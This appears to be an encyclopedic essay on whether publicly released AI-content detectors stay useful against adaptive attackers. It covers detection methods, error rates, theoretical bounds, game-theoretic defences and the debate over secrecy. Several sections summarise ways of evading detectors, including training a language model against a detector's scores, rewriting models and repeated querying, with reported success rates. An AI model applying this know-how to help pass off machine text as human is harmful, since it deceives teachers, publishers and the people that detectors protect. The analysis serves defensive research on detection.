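# Whether publicly released AI-content detectors stay useful once attackers can train against them

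## How AI-content detectors work and what attackers can learn from them

An AI-content detector is a program that scores how likely a piece of content, such as an essay, photograph, voice recording or video, is to be AI-made. Users usually see the score as a percentage or a label such as "AI-generated". Teachers run detectors on homework, publishers run them on submissions, and researchers use them to measure how much of the scientific literature now comes from language models. Some people whose content is checked want it to pass. An adaptive attacker is someone who changes their content, or the model that makes it, in response to what a detector catches. Their success depends a good deal on what the detector measures and how much of the detector they can see.

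### Judging content by its traces

Most detectors search finished content for traces of the process that made it. Some are classifiers, which developers build by training a neural network on labelled human and AI examples to tell the two apart. For *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed passages from mathematical papers of 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had 15 language models write replacements from the rest of each paper. This paired every human passage with an AI passage on the same subject, so the network could not rely on topic alone to distinguish them. They then trained an existing 27-billion-parameter model on tens of thousands of these pairs until it gave a usable probability of AI authorship.

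Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) argued in *DetectGPT* that classifiers overfit to the topics in their training data and need retraining for each new language model. They proposed a detector from the other family, statistical tests, which use a language model's own probabilities and need no labelled examples.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. A detector can run a finished text through the model, note the probability of each word that actually occurs, and average the logarithms. Text made of likely words scores high. (Perplexity, a common term in this field, is the inverse measure, roughly how unpredictable the text is to the model.) Machine text tends to be more predictable because a generator draws each word from such a list of probabilities, mostly from near the top. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adds that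 models learn the collective habits of many writers, whereas a single person picks words to fit a meaning and has no particular pull towards the statistically likely one. Because language models learn from similar material, a test can often score a text with a different model from the one that wrote it.

The simplest test puts a threshold on the average. DetectGPT makes around a hundred slightly altered copies of a passage and checks whether the alterations make it less probable. Machine text tends to sit near a local peak, so most changes lead downhill, while changes to human text can go either way. Fast-DetectGPT gets a similar signal far more cheaply by comparing the words in the passage with the alternatives the model might have drawn at the same positions:

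d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here log p(x) is the log-probability of the passage, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of the sampled alternatives. In the 2023 tests, scores clustered around 3 for machine-written passages and around 0 for human-written ones. Binoculars, another widely used test, compares the perplexities that two models assign to the same text.

Detectors for other media work in similar ways. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) packages 61 publicly downloadable detectors for text, images and audio. Some of the image detectors look for marks that a generator leaves when it enlarges a small internal picture to full size, or for odd patterns in the image's frequencies. Others pass the image through part of a generator and measure how much it changes, since a generator reproduces its own kind of output more accurately. Audio detectors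 use tiny irregularities in the raw waveform or features learned by large speech models.

Human writing can also contain the traces that detectors look for. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven popular detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. Its edits had made the prose less predictable, which the detectors scored as more human. Those detectors are old, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but second-language writers and careful technical authors can still write predictably without using AI.

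Schnell also gives the general limit. Suppose half of all texts are human and half AI, and a detector somehow has perfect knowledge of how probable every text is under each source. Its average error is then

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce texts with identical frequencies and 1 if no text could come from both. No cleverer algorithm beats this. Longer texts can carry more evidence and so raise TV. An adaptive attacker works in the other direction, moving AI output into the region where human writing already lives, and a detector's score is a fairly good guide to which direction that is.

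A watermark is a statistical signal that the generator adds as it produces content. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, recording where the file came from and how it was edited. Because both are added at the source, they need the cooperation of whoever makes the content, unlike detectors that work from traces.

### Measuring a detector's errors

Either kind of detector produces a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which content counts as AI-made. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-made content that the detector wrongly flags at that threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI-made content that it catches. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a fair comparison holds one fixed and measures the other. For example, TPR at 1% FPR is the share of AI-made content that a detector catches when it flags 1% of human-made content.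 *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) advises institutions to first set a "policy cap", the highest FPR they can accept, and then see how much AI-made content the detector still catches.

The other common measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random AI-made item above a random human-made one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient but can also make it misleading.

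Suppose a school runs a detector on 100 human essays and 100 AI essays. The five highest scores go to human essays by students with a stiff textbook style, followed by all 100 AI essays and then the other 95 human essays. A randomly chosen AI essay outranks a randomly chosen human essay 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. But if the school requires a 1% FPR, it can flag only one human essay. The threshold must then be above the second-highest score, so the detector catches none of the AI essays.

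Real detectors show a milder version of the same thing. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested Fast-DetectGPT on text written by four small language models. It had an AUROC of 0.990 and caught 91.2% of the text at a 1% false positive rate. On human text that the same models had rewritten, the AUROC was still fairly high at 0.874, but the share caught fell to 30.8%, even though the models had not been instructed to evade detection.

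A detector's FPR also depends on which human writing it is tested on and what counts as AI-made. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors on Kazakh text, found that one widely downloaded detector flagged 81.4% of human passages and usually scored human text as more likely to be AI than machine text (AUROC 0.292). *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays from before ChatGPT and found very low FPRs when only the "AI" label counted as AI use. Pangram's FPR was much higher when "mixed" labels also counted. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found high FPRs even for Pangram, particularly under definitions of AI text that aren't based on how it was produced. So the 0.004% FPR that Pangram reports for its current version may be accurate for the content and definition it used but a poor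 guide to its FPR in other uses.

Pangram 4 and GPTZero are services that sell scores. EditLens, a trained classifier, and Binoculars are there for anyone to download. Huang and colleagues ran several of these on passages from frontier models in mathematical papers, at an FPR of 0.1%:

| Detector | Kind | How people get it | Prose caught | Proofs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | statistical test | download | 0.1% | 0.1% |
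| Fast-DetectGPT | statistical test | download | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| EditLens (Llama version) | classifier | download | 24.5% | 0.0% |
| Pangram 4, threshold reset | classifier | paid service | 87.1% | 65.6% |
| SnapJudge | classifier | download | 92.8% | 91.8% |

This material is hard for any detector built for ordinary prose, and SnapJudge had the advantages of training on it and working from page images, which preserve the formulas. Still, the last row is evidence that downloadable detectors need not be weaker than commercial ones, though most have been. Releasing the weights does not in itself make a detector weak on content whose makers are not trying to beat it.

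An attacker controls the AI-made content that the TPR depends on, but not the human-made content that the FPR depends on. A successful attack therefore lowers the TPR while the FPR stays the same. The defender can lower the threshold to catch more AI-made content, but this also causes more false accusations.

### What an attacker can see

Attackers learn by submitting content to a detector, seeing the result, and adjusting. With the fullest access, they have the detector's weights, the numbers that determine its scores. They can then run it on their own machine as often as they like, unobserved. They can also compute gradients, which show which small changes to the input would lower the score fastest. This is simplest for images, because pixels can be changed very slightly. Text takes more work because words come in whole units. The developer also cannot take the weights back, so a withdrawn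 detector keeps working on every machine that has a copy.

At the next level down, the attacker can get unlimited scores from the detector but doesn't have its weights. They can no longer calculate which change will lower the score, but they can try many versions and keep the one that scores lowest, or train a rewriting model with the score as its reward. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) assumes an attacker of this kind, who can see a detector's confidence but not its gradients or parameters. The detectors used in training were open, but Ranganath and Ramesh deliberately did not use their internals.

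Metered scores provide the same information, but with a price, a limit or an account attached. In practice, this can greatly restrict how many texts an attacker can score. The training run in *StealthRL* used 10,000 texts, several rewrites of each and three passes through the data, or roughly 240,000 rewrites to score. Huang and colleagues, who used Pangram 4 only for comparison, could afford to score 3,000 pairs of passages. Metering can also help the seller notice a customer who submits fifty versions of one essay. However, some paid services return detailed results for each query. According to its documentation, Pangram 3.1 returns a likelihood, a label, a confidence and a position for each span of text, so a customer learns which sentences were flagged as AI-written.

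When a detector gives only verdicts, the attacker sees "AI" or "human" without a score. A rewrite that moves the score halfway to the threshold gets the same answer as one that doesn't move it at all, so evading the detector takes many more attempts. One product can offer two levels of detail. When Pangram released version 3.0, The Decoder reported that paying customers saw a breakdown into four categories, while free users saw a simplified verdict that labeled lightly assisted text "Human".

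At the lowest level of access, the attacker sees nothing because an institution runs a private detector and keeps the results to itself. The attacker can still practise on a surrogate, a detector they can run themselves, and hope for transfer, meaning that content tuned to pass the surrogate also passes the private detector. Results are also hard to keep completely secret. If a platform deletes flagged posts, the attacker can infer verdicts from the deletions, though this feedback is slow and noisy. And an institution that keeps its results secret gains less if it uses a commercial detector, because the attacker can buy scores from the same company.

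An open detector is one whose weights or code anyone can download and run without limit. A closed detector's workings are secret, whether outsiders get scores, verdicts or nothing. Many products fall between these two extremes. For example, a free web checker's code is secret, but anyone with a browser has query access, the ability to submit content and see the score or verdict.

### What "useful" can mean

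The most demanding use of a detector is as proof against an individual. Schnell considers a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, applied to 10,000 essays, 1% of them AI-made. It flags 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so a flagged essay has about a 16% chance of being AI-made. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% raises that chance to only about 49%. If half the essays are AI-made, the original detector's flags are right 95% of the time. Even a correct flag doesn't establish what a particular student did or whether it broke a rule, which requires separate evidence. Pangram acknowledges in its documentation for version 3.3 that its error rate is not zero and that false accusations can do serious harm.

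In triage, the detector picks out items for a person to examine, and the person decides. A somewhat higher FPR is tolerable here, but Ranganath and Ramesh point out that every alert still takes reviewers' time and puts someone under suspicion. They treat 1% as a strict setting for triage and 5% as a looser one. Evasion causes a different problem, because a text that passes the detector never reaches the reviewer.

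A detector can also serve to estimate how common AI content is across a whole population, with no finding about anyone in it. Huang and colleagues used SnapJudge this way on the research archive arXiv, where it flagged 23.1% of mathematics prose passages and 17.6% of proofs in August 2026, up from essentially zero before 2023. Known errors do little damage to such an estimate, because one can correct for them:

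AI share = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% flags 20% of passages, the AI share is about 24%. This estimate depends on knowing the error rates. If evasion has cut the TPR to 40% without the analyst knowing, the true share is about 49%, but the analyst still reports 24%. A few skilled evaders would barely change the estimate, but a popular humanizer (a tool that rewrites AI-made text so that detectors don't flag it) could change it a lot.

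The last sense of "useful" is making evasion harder. A detector that a determined person can beat may still be worth running if beating it takes money, skill or time, or makes the text worse. A student who wants to save an evening may give up if evasion takes too much work, and even a little extra time or money per message adds up for a spammer sending a million. By this standard a detector fails only when it becomes easy to beat for the people it is meant to stop, and one person with the skill to build a humanizer can make it easy for everyone else.

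## The case that publishing a detector defeats it

Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) argue in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* that the more accessible a detector becomes, the more easily people can circumvent it, a problem they named the detection dilemma. They wrote about faked images, audio and video as of the end of 2020, but researchers now make much the same argument about text.

The paper is based on three hour-long workshops with ten people. Three worked in research and development at global media organisations, three worked on products or policy at large technology companies, two were machine-learning researchers, and two specialised in human rights and the threat from misinformation. The participants then had three weeks to comment on the early ideas. The workshops didn't test any attacks, so the result is informed opinion from the kinds of people who build and use detectors.

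The paper uses personas, invented characters who stand for kinds of attacker, to work out who would circumvent a detector. Nation-state Nancy runs a secret military team with its own researchers. Market-manipulator Mike has similar skills and may need to fool trading algorithms for only a fraction of a second. Propagandist Paul and Bully Bob rely on consumer apps and couldn't beat a good detector by themselves, but two people who mean no harm make it easy for them. Researcher Roberta publishes ways of beating detectors because she thinks exposing weaknesses leads to stronger systems. Open Ophelia, a student, wants to make funnier TikToks, so she builds Roberta's code into a free video editor, which makes the evasion method available to everyone who uses it.

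Leibowicz and colleagues go on to consider five levels of exposure and who could defeat a detector at each:

| What outsiders get | Who can defeat the detector |
|---|---|
| The trained model | Any determined attacker, and then anyone who uses that attacker's tools |
| Unlimited queries | Any determined attacker, by repeated trial |
| The design without the trained weights | Teams with the skill, data and computing power to train their own copy |
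| Limited queries, for vetted users | In the paper's example, only Nancy, using a journalist's stolen password |
| Nothing | Nobody can aim at it, but it still misses kinds of fake that its training data lacked |

Detectors can lose much of their accuracy on new videos even when nobody made those videos to fool them. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, the entry that ranked first on Facebook's own test videos was about 83% accurate on them but only about 57% accurate on videos from real users, where it ranked 905th. The best entry on the user videos was only about 65% accurate.

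Leibowicz and colleagues conclude that no single approach is best, and recommend "goldilocks exposure", which means sharing detectors neither too widely nor too narrowly. Too much sharing helps attackers, but with too little, fewer people work on detection and most defenders never get the latest tools. A small group of trusted organisations might share the strongest detectors. Civil-society groups would vet journalists and others for limited access to weaker ones, and send the most dangerous material to be checked with the stronger ones. Platforms could also reveal less by delaying their response to a flagged post, or by publishing only aggregate statistics. Leibowicz and colleagues worry that such a system would leave journalists in poorer countries with little access, and they don't fully resolve this problem.

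### The argument in four premises

The argument has four premises: attackers can access the detector, they can use its score to find changes that help them evade detection, those changes are easy to make, and defenders cannot respond as fast.

Attackers can access any open detector. It is also hard to keep them from accessing a closed detector that is on sale, because the seller can't easily tell a customer who is checking essays from one who is practising evasion. Attackers who use someone else's evasion tool, as Paul and Bob do, don't need access to the detector.

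A detector's score helps an attacker see which changes bring a fake closer to passing. Even yes-or-no answers help. Leibowicz and colleagues estimate that an attacker could beat a detector that is 99.9% accurate by submitting, on average, 1,000 slightly different versions of the same fake. This assumes that each version has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, but near-copies tend to get similar scores, so blind trying could take longer. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) used detectors' scores to retrain the model that writes the text. They had a language model write two passages from the same prompt, then trained it to prefer the one the detector scored as more human.

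In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of feedback helps attackers evade detectors of text watermarks. When attackers changed a tenth of the words, they removed one common watermark from 1.5% of texts with no detector to consult, 1.6% with yes-or-no verdicts, and 72.2% with a score for every token (a word or part of a word). When they rewrote the whole text, the figures were 70.4%, 81.4% and 99.9%. Detailed scores made light editing far more effective, but rewriting the whole text usually removed the watermark even without a detector. The harm from publication is only the increase over what attackers can achieve without the detector, and the premise doesn't establish how large that increase is.

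The premise that evasion is cheap has the most direct support. Nicks and colleagues estimate that their whole procedure takes a few hundred dollars and a few hours of training on consumer hardware. For the commercial detectors they studied, enough queries to train on typically cost less than $150. Quality can also suffer, because a model trained too hard on the detector's score starts to write nonsense. But the money is spent only once. The retrained model writes at its usual speed, so each evasive essay costs no more to produce than an ordinary one.

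How quickly each side can adapt is harder to judge. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025), an overview of generative AI, treats detection as a sequential game in which the detector sets a test and the adversary adapts to it. Publishing the detector gives the attacker a fixed target and immediate feedback. The defender has to notice that some text is evading detection, collect examples that nobody has labelled, retrain without flagging more human writers, and get the new version to every user. Nicks and colleagues argue that attackers could then repeat the procedure against the new detector. They may well be right, but this shows only that each detector can be beaten. How much of the time a detector works depends on how quickly attackers break it and how quickly defenders replace it.

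### Restricting detectors or abandoning them

People draw two conclusions from these premises. One is that access to detectors should be restricted, as Leibowicz and colleagues propose. This accepts most of the argument but tries to make the first premise false for as many attackers as possible. According to Milis and colleagues, most providers still keep their watermark detectors secret, mainly for fear that attackers would use the feedback, so anyone who wants to check a text depends on each provider for access. Milis and colleagues doubt that this much secrecy is necessary and propose publishing half of the watermark's key while keeping the other half private.

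The other conclusion is to stop relying on detectors altogether. Nicks and colleagues advised this for both public and closed detectors, after training models against downloadable detectors and commercial services. They also thought robust detection might be unsolvable in practice. They cite Vanderbilt University, which switched off its detector in 2023. By their account, the university did so because of the number of false accusations at a 1% false positive rate, which would be a problem even if no student tried to evade detection.

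The second of these conclusions undercuts the first. If closed detectors fail too, then publication isn't what defeats a detector, and keeping one secret gives up outside scrutiny and wider access for no benefit. The case for closed detectors requires that they hold up noticeably better than published ones because attackers can practise only on other tools, and experiments can settle whether they do.

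Experiments on today's detectors can't settle whether to give up on all future ones. Justifying giving up on them would take an argument that applies to detectors nobody has built yet.

### A ceiling on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, offered such a reason. It builds on the same total variation distance (TV) that limits a detector's average error. To compute TV, take each possible text s, find the difference between the probability M(s) that the machine produces it and the probability H(s) that a human does, ignore the sign, add up all the differences and halve the total:

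TV = ½ × Σ |M(s) − H(s)|

Suppose every text is either stiff or loose, and nothing else about it matters. An AI writes stiffly 60% of the time and people 40%. The difference is 0.2 for stiff texts and 0.2 for loose ones, so the total variation distance (TV), which is half their sum, is 0.2.

TV is also the largest gap that any detector can open between its true and false positive rates. Flagging every stiff text catches 60% of AI texts and 40% of human ones, a gap of 0.2, and no other rule does better. So at any threshold,

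TPR ≤ FPR + TV

AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR. Capping the curve's height at every point therefore caps the area:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

With TV at 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The limit on TPR at a low false positive rate is often more telling:

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
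| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.99 | 90% |

The last row follows an example in the paper. To catch 90% of AI text while flagging 1% of human text, a detector needs the two kinds of text to be almost entirely separate. The bound is the same whether the detector is public or secret, so it supports abandoning detectors rather than keeping them secret, provided that TV is small or will become small.

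### What more samples can do

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that defenders often have many texts from one source. In their example, a single post from a suspected Twitter bot might be impossible to judge, but a defender can examine hundreds of posts from the same account.

The stiff and loose texts show how this works. Take 101 posts from one account, and flag the account if most of them are stiff. This catches about 98% of AI accounts and wrongly flags about 2% of human ones, even though TV for a single post is only 0.2. If TV is 0.1 instead (say 55% stiff against 45%), the same accuracy takes about 400 posts. Halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of samples needed, in line with Chakraborty and colleagues' result that the number grows as

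(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A))

where A is the AUROC that the defender wants. This assumes that the samples are independent. Posts that repeat one another carry less new evidence, so the defender needs more of them.

The reply is consistent with the bound, because the 101 posts can be treated as a single long text, and the TV between AI and human bundles of that size is about 0.96. The two papers differ mainly over how much text a defender can expect to have. Chakraborty and colleagues' tests relied heavily on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model. In them, judging two passages together instead of one raised a simple classifier's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing lowered detection by about 15%, but longer texts still helped. However, the paraphraser was not trained against a detector, so this was a fairly weak attack.

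Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, tried a much harder attack. They trained a model to rewrite AI text in the style of a particular person, and also to fool a detector built specially to recognise its rewrites. On single documents, it evaded all nine detectors in the study. They then averaged each detector's scores over several documents from the same source. The rewrites still evaded detection with up to about 50 Reddit comments, but five blog posts were enough to detect them. These figures somewhat favour the defender, since they use whichever detector did best at each sample size, and a real defender wouldn't know in advance which one that was.

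More samples also help only if the detector still tends to rate AI text as more machine-like than human text. In the same study, training models against Fast-DetectGPT cut its AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35, so it tended to do the reverse. Averaging a hundred of its scores would make it more consistently wrong, unless the defender knew to look for text that seemed suspiciously human. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the best possible detector can separate the two sources given enough text, but this doesn't guarantee that a published detector can do so once attackers have trained against it.

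### When the attacker can withhold samples

Rivera Soto and colleagues acknowledge that defenders see only what users choose to expose, but point out that many institutions already hold several texts per person. Universities keep earlier essays, conference organisers can pool all of a reviewer's reports, and platforms store posting histories.

These collections aren't equally useful. Pooling a reviewer's reports works if the reviewer used AI for all of them. A student who uses AI for one essay out of ten gives the university only one AI sample, however many essays it keeps. Comparing that essay with the other nine can show that it is out of character, which may be useful, but that is a different test from combining evidence across ten suspect texts.

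Mixing in human text weakens the evidence that an account uses AI. If a model writes half of an account's posts and a person writes the rest, the distance between that account's posts and ordinary human posts is half what it would be for a pure bot. The defender then needs about four times as many posts to detect the account. If the model writes only a tenth of the posts, the defender needs about a hundred times as many.

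Someone running a large campaign can instead spread it over many new accounts, each with only a few posts. The defender can still pool the posts after linking the accounts by other means, such as shared payment details or coordinated timing, but this relies mostly on the linking rather than the detector. Other attackers need only one item, such as an admissions essay or a forged letter. A fake video released just before an election can do its damage before there is a second one to compare it with. Mike's fake needs to survive for only a fraction of a second, and Bob's for a few hours.

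So the reply works best for persistent sources that publish a lot under one name, such as spam accounts and content farms, and least well for accusations against individuals.

### Whether the distance is shrinking

The argument for abandonment also depends on TV being small, which the bound doesn't show. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models imitate human text more closely, but they acknowledge that this is hard to verify because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts. They instead trained small networks on artificial three-token sequences, where they could compute TV exactly, and found that it fell as the networks grew. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 with human web text after sorting the vocabulary into five groups, and the estimated TV again fell as model size increased. But treating thousands of different words as the same discards most of what might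 distinguish GPT-2's text from human text, so the real TV could have been far larger.

Later writers sometimes state the conclusion more firmly than this. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a paper on education, says that as human and AI text grow more alike, "for instance, when TV < 0.2", even the best detectors become unreliable. The value of 0.2 comes from an illustration in Sadasivan and colleagues' paper, not from a measurement of any model.

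Current detectors give a better idea of the distance, because the inequality also implies that TV is large whenever a detector performs well. SnapJudge's results on mathematical prose, for example, imply a TV of at least about 0.93. Although models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, their ordinary output in this field was still far from matching human writing.

An adaptive attacker doesn't submit ordinary output. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) praises several detectors' performance on text from unmodified models but calls text from fine-tuned models "impossible to detect", and doubts that automated detection has a long-term future. Rivera Soto and colleagues' results suggest that this is overstated. The models that lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC to 0.35 barely affected StyleDetect, which compares a text's writing style with samples of AI text. StyleDetect's AUROC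 fell from 0.97 to 0.96, which is possible only if TV was still at least 0.72. StyleDetect did have 100 samples of each model's writing from before that model was retrained, but it also held up in tests with samples from other models. The retraining had therefore fooled one detector without bringing the text very close to human writing. Getting closer required the purpose-built rewriting model, which needed examples of real people's writing and took about ten times as long to produce each text.

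## The case that detectors can be public and stay useful

An attack that fools one detector can still leave AI text quite different from human text, as StyleDetect's results showed. A published detector might therefore stay useful if it relied on differences that attackers can't easily remove. Cryptographers have long expected ciphers to meet a similar standard, staying secure even when their designs are known. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers in 1883, and the second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher must not depend on a secret design, so that its capture by the enemy causes no trouble. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can change whenever they like, has to stay secret.

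*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to machine learning, advising anyone who evaluates a defence to assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works. A defence that survives this attacker will also survive one who knows less, but the reverse isn't true. If a detector passes such a test, its developer can safely publish it, though the principle doesn't imply that any detector will pass.

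### What could serve as a detector's key

A cipher can stay secure after its design is published because the design is of little use without the key. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, a wrong guess reveals nothing about the message, and users can instantly replace a lost key. Carlini and colleagues accept that a machine-learning defence may also keep a secret, as long as the defender can easily replace the secret and an attacker can't learn anything about it by querying the system.

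A detector's weights make a poor secret. Replacing them takes another training run, and the new weights will probably respond to much the same traces as the old ones. Attackers don't need to extract the weights either, since they can use the detector's scores alone to learn which changes help them evade detection. The threshold is easier to replace, but moving it changes how many people the detector wrongly flags, and attackers can aim for scores well below any plausible threshold.

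Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, used a secret closer to a key. Their detectors detected ordinary photo editing, such as smoothing and contrast adjustment, rather than AI-made images. They trained each detector on only 20 statistics, picked at random from a list of 686 about neighbouring pixels. The attacker knew the full list, the training data and the design, but not which 20 the detector used. There are more than 10³⁸ possible choices, roughly as many as there are 128-bit keys.

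Attacks on a detector that used all 686 statistics succeeded every time. Against the 20-statistic detectors, the same attacks succeeded between 29% and 59% of the time, depending on the type of editing and the strength of the attack. Without an attack, these detectors missed at most 1.3% of edited images. Keeping the choice of statistics secret helped, but much less than a cipher's key would. The attacker didn't need to know which 20 were used, because all the statistics respond to the same editing, and an image altered to evade a detector that uses all of them often evades one that uses a random subset.

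Chen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker couldn't query the detector. *Sitatapatra* (2019), a defence that builds a key into a neural network, has a similar limit. An attacker who can observe one copy's inputs and outputs can still learn to fool that copy, but the resulting images don't fool copies with different keys. A developer could therefore publish a detector's design and let each university train its own copy with a private key. This would satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, but students couldn't run their university's copy, and someone would have to maintain every copy. *Sitatapatra* concedes that individual keys would be impractical for cheap mass-market products.

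Watermarks have keys, but the thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) points out that letting outsiders run the detector can still help them remove or forge the mark.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a good argument for publishing a detector's design. It supports publishing the complete, working detector only if the detector needs no secret, meaning that the traces it measures are hard to remove even for someone who knows exactly what they are.

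### Building a detector for the attacker's reply

One way to build such a detector is to predict how attackers will respond and design for it from the start. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between a spam filter and a spammer. The filter uses naive Bayes, a standard method at the time. It scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and flags the message if the total is above a threshold.

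In the simplest version of the game, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses one point for each word added to it. Suppose a message scores 6 above the filter's threshold and each innocent-looking word lowers its score by 0.5. The spammer adds 12 words, since losing 12 points to gain 20 is worthwhile. A message that scores 11 above the threshold would need 22 words, and adding them would lose more points than getting through would gain, so the spammer sends it unchanged and the filter catches it.

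The filter then adjusts to this strategy. For any message x′ that arrives, it works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

A message padded with a dozen innocent words may score just below the old threshold. The filter still flags it if many spam messages would look like that after padding, because their probabilities add up to a large sum. The probabilities for legitimate mail stay the same, because the model assumes that legitimate senders don't adapt.

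Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The table gives the number of spam messages that each filter missed at their mildest penalty for false positives:

| What the spammer could do | Ordinary filter | Adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
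| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words defeated the ordinary filter completely, but the adjusted filter did as well as if there had been no attack. It flagged only one legitimate message, in the synonym test. These results show that a filter can stay useful even when an attacker knows everything about it, provided the defender can predict how the attacker will use that knowledge.

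This prediction is easier in the game than in practice. Each side knows what the other stands to gain or lose, and the spammer knows the ordinary filter in full, as if its owner had published it. But the spammer doesn't expect the owner to adjust the filter, so the owner moves last, whereas the attacker moves last when a developer publishes a detector.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran a repeated version, in which the spammer learned an approximation of each new filter from its outputs and attacked that. The adjusted filter beat an ordinary one in every round, but the game never reached a stable state. Once the spammer had used a set of padding words, the filter learned to treat them as suspicious. The spammer then dropped them, the filter came to treat them as harmless again, and the spammer went back to them. Even here, the filter adjusted after the spammer moved in each round.

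The case for publishing detectors would be stronger if attackers and defenders reached a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The attacker would then gain nothing from learning the defender's strategy. Dalvi and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium always exists in a simplified game where each possible change to a message either has a fixed cost or is impossible. But finding it requires knowing the probability of every possible message, and the detector might catch very little even at equilibrium. The defender's strategy might also involve random choices, which would have to stay secret, like a key. More than twenty years later, *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* still treats the best strategies for AI-content detection as an open theoretical question.

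Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that attackers have perfect knowledge. But they also gave efficient methods for reverse-engineering simple filters, which suggests that secrecy may not protect such filters for long. Publishing a detector gives attackers that knowledge anyway. The defender's knowledge of the attacker is the harder condition to meet. A spammer who can only add words has few options, and even using synonyms raised the share of spam that the adjusted filter missed from 19% to 34%. An attacker with a language model can easily rewrite every sentence. Rivera Soto and colleagues' rewriting model evaded even the detector built to recognise it, at least on single documents.

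### What secrecy costs

A defender who keeps a detector secret may find it harder to predict how people will respond, because they will be responding to their guesses about it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied this problem mainly through lending, where applicants change their behaviour to get approved. They consider a bank that designs its rule to withstand such gaming, and ask how much accuracy it loses by keeping the rule secret. They call this loss the price of opacity:

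price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the real rule and f̂ is the applicants' guess at it. The first term is the share of applicants the bank misjudges when they adjust to their guess, and the second is the share when they adjust to the real rule. A positive price means the bank would make fewer mistakes if it published the rule.

Suppose applicants' credit scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and only those who start with a score of at least 0 will repay. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming more reliable, and will raise them by up to 2 points to get approved. The bank therefore requires a score of 2. If it publishes this threshold, everyone who would repay will reach it and nobody else will, so the bank makes no mistakes.

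Now suppose the bank keeps its threshold of 2 secret and applicants guess that it is 1.9. Those who need to raise their scores stop at 1.9, so the bank rejects every reliable applicant who started below 2, or about 48% of all applicants. This happens even though the guess was nearly right, with only 0.6% of applicants originally scoring between 1.9 and 2. If they guess 2.1 instead, the only reliable applicants the bank rejects are those who started below 0.1 and decided that approval wasn't worth the effort, or about 4% of all applicants.

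In Ghalme and colleagues' simulations of this set-up, applicants learned the threshold from examples of the bank's decisions. Keeping the threshold secret initially added around 50 percentage points to the bank's error rate. The increase levelled off at about 30 points after roughly 100 examples, even though the applicants' guesses were by then very accurate. The researchers also simulated how people might adjust 20,222 real loan requests from the lending site Prosper. In that simulation, secrecy added about 9 points when applicants had seen few decisions, and still added about 4 when they had seen 4,096. In another simulation, however, secrecy helped the bank, because applicants' wrong guesses made its decisions more accurate.

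Secrecy is more likely to help with detectors. A bank loses good customers when reliable applicants misjudge its rule, but a detector's operator wants attackers to misjudge the detector. If everyone in the lending example were trying to pass off AI text as human, the guess of 1.9 would leave everyone who had to adjust just short of passing, so secrecy would only help the operator.

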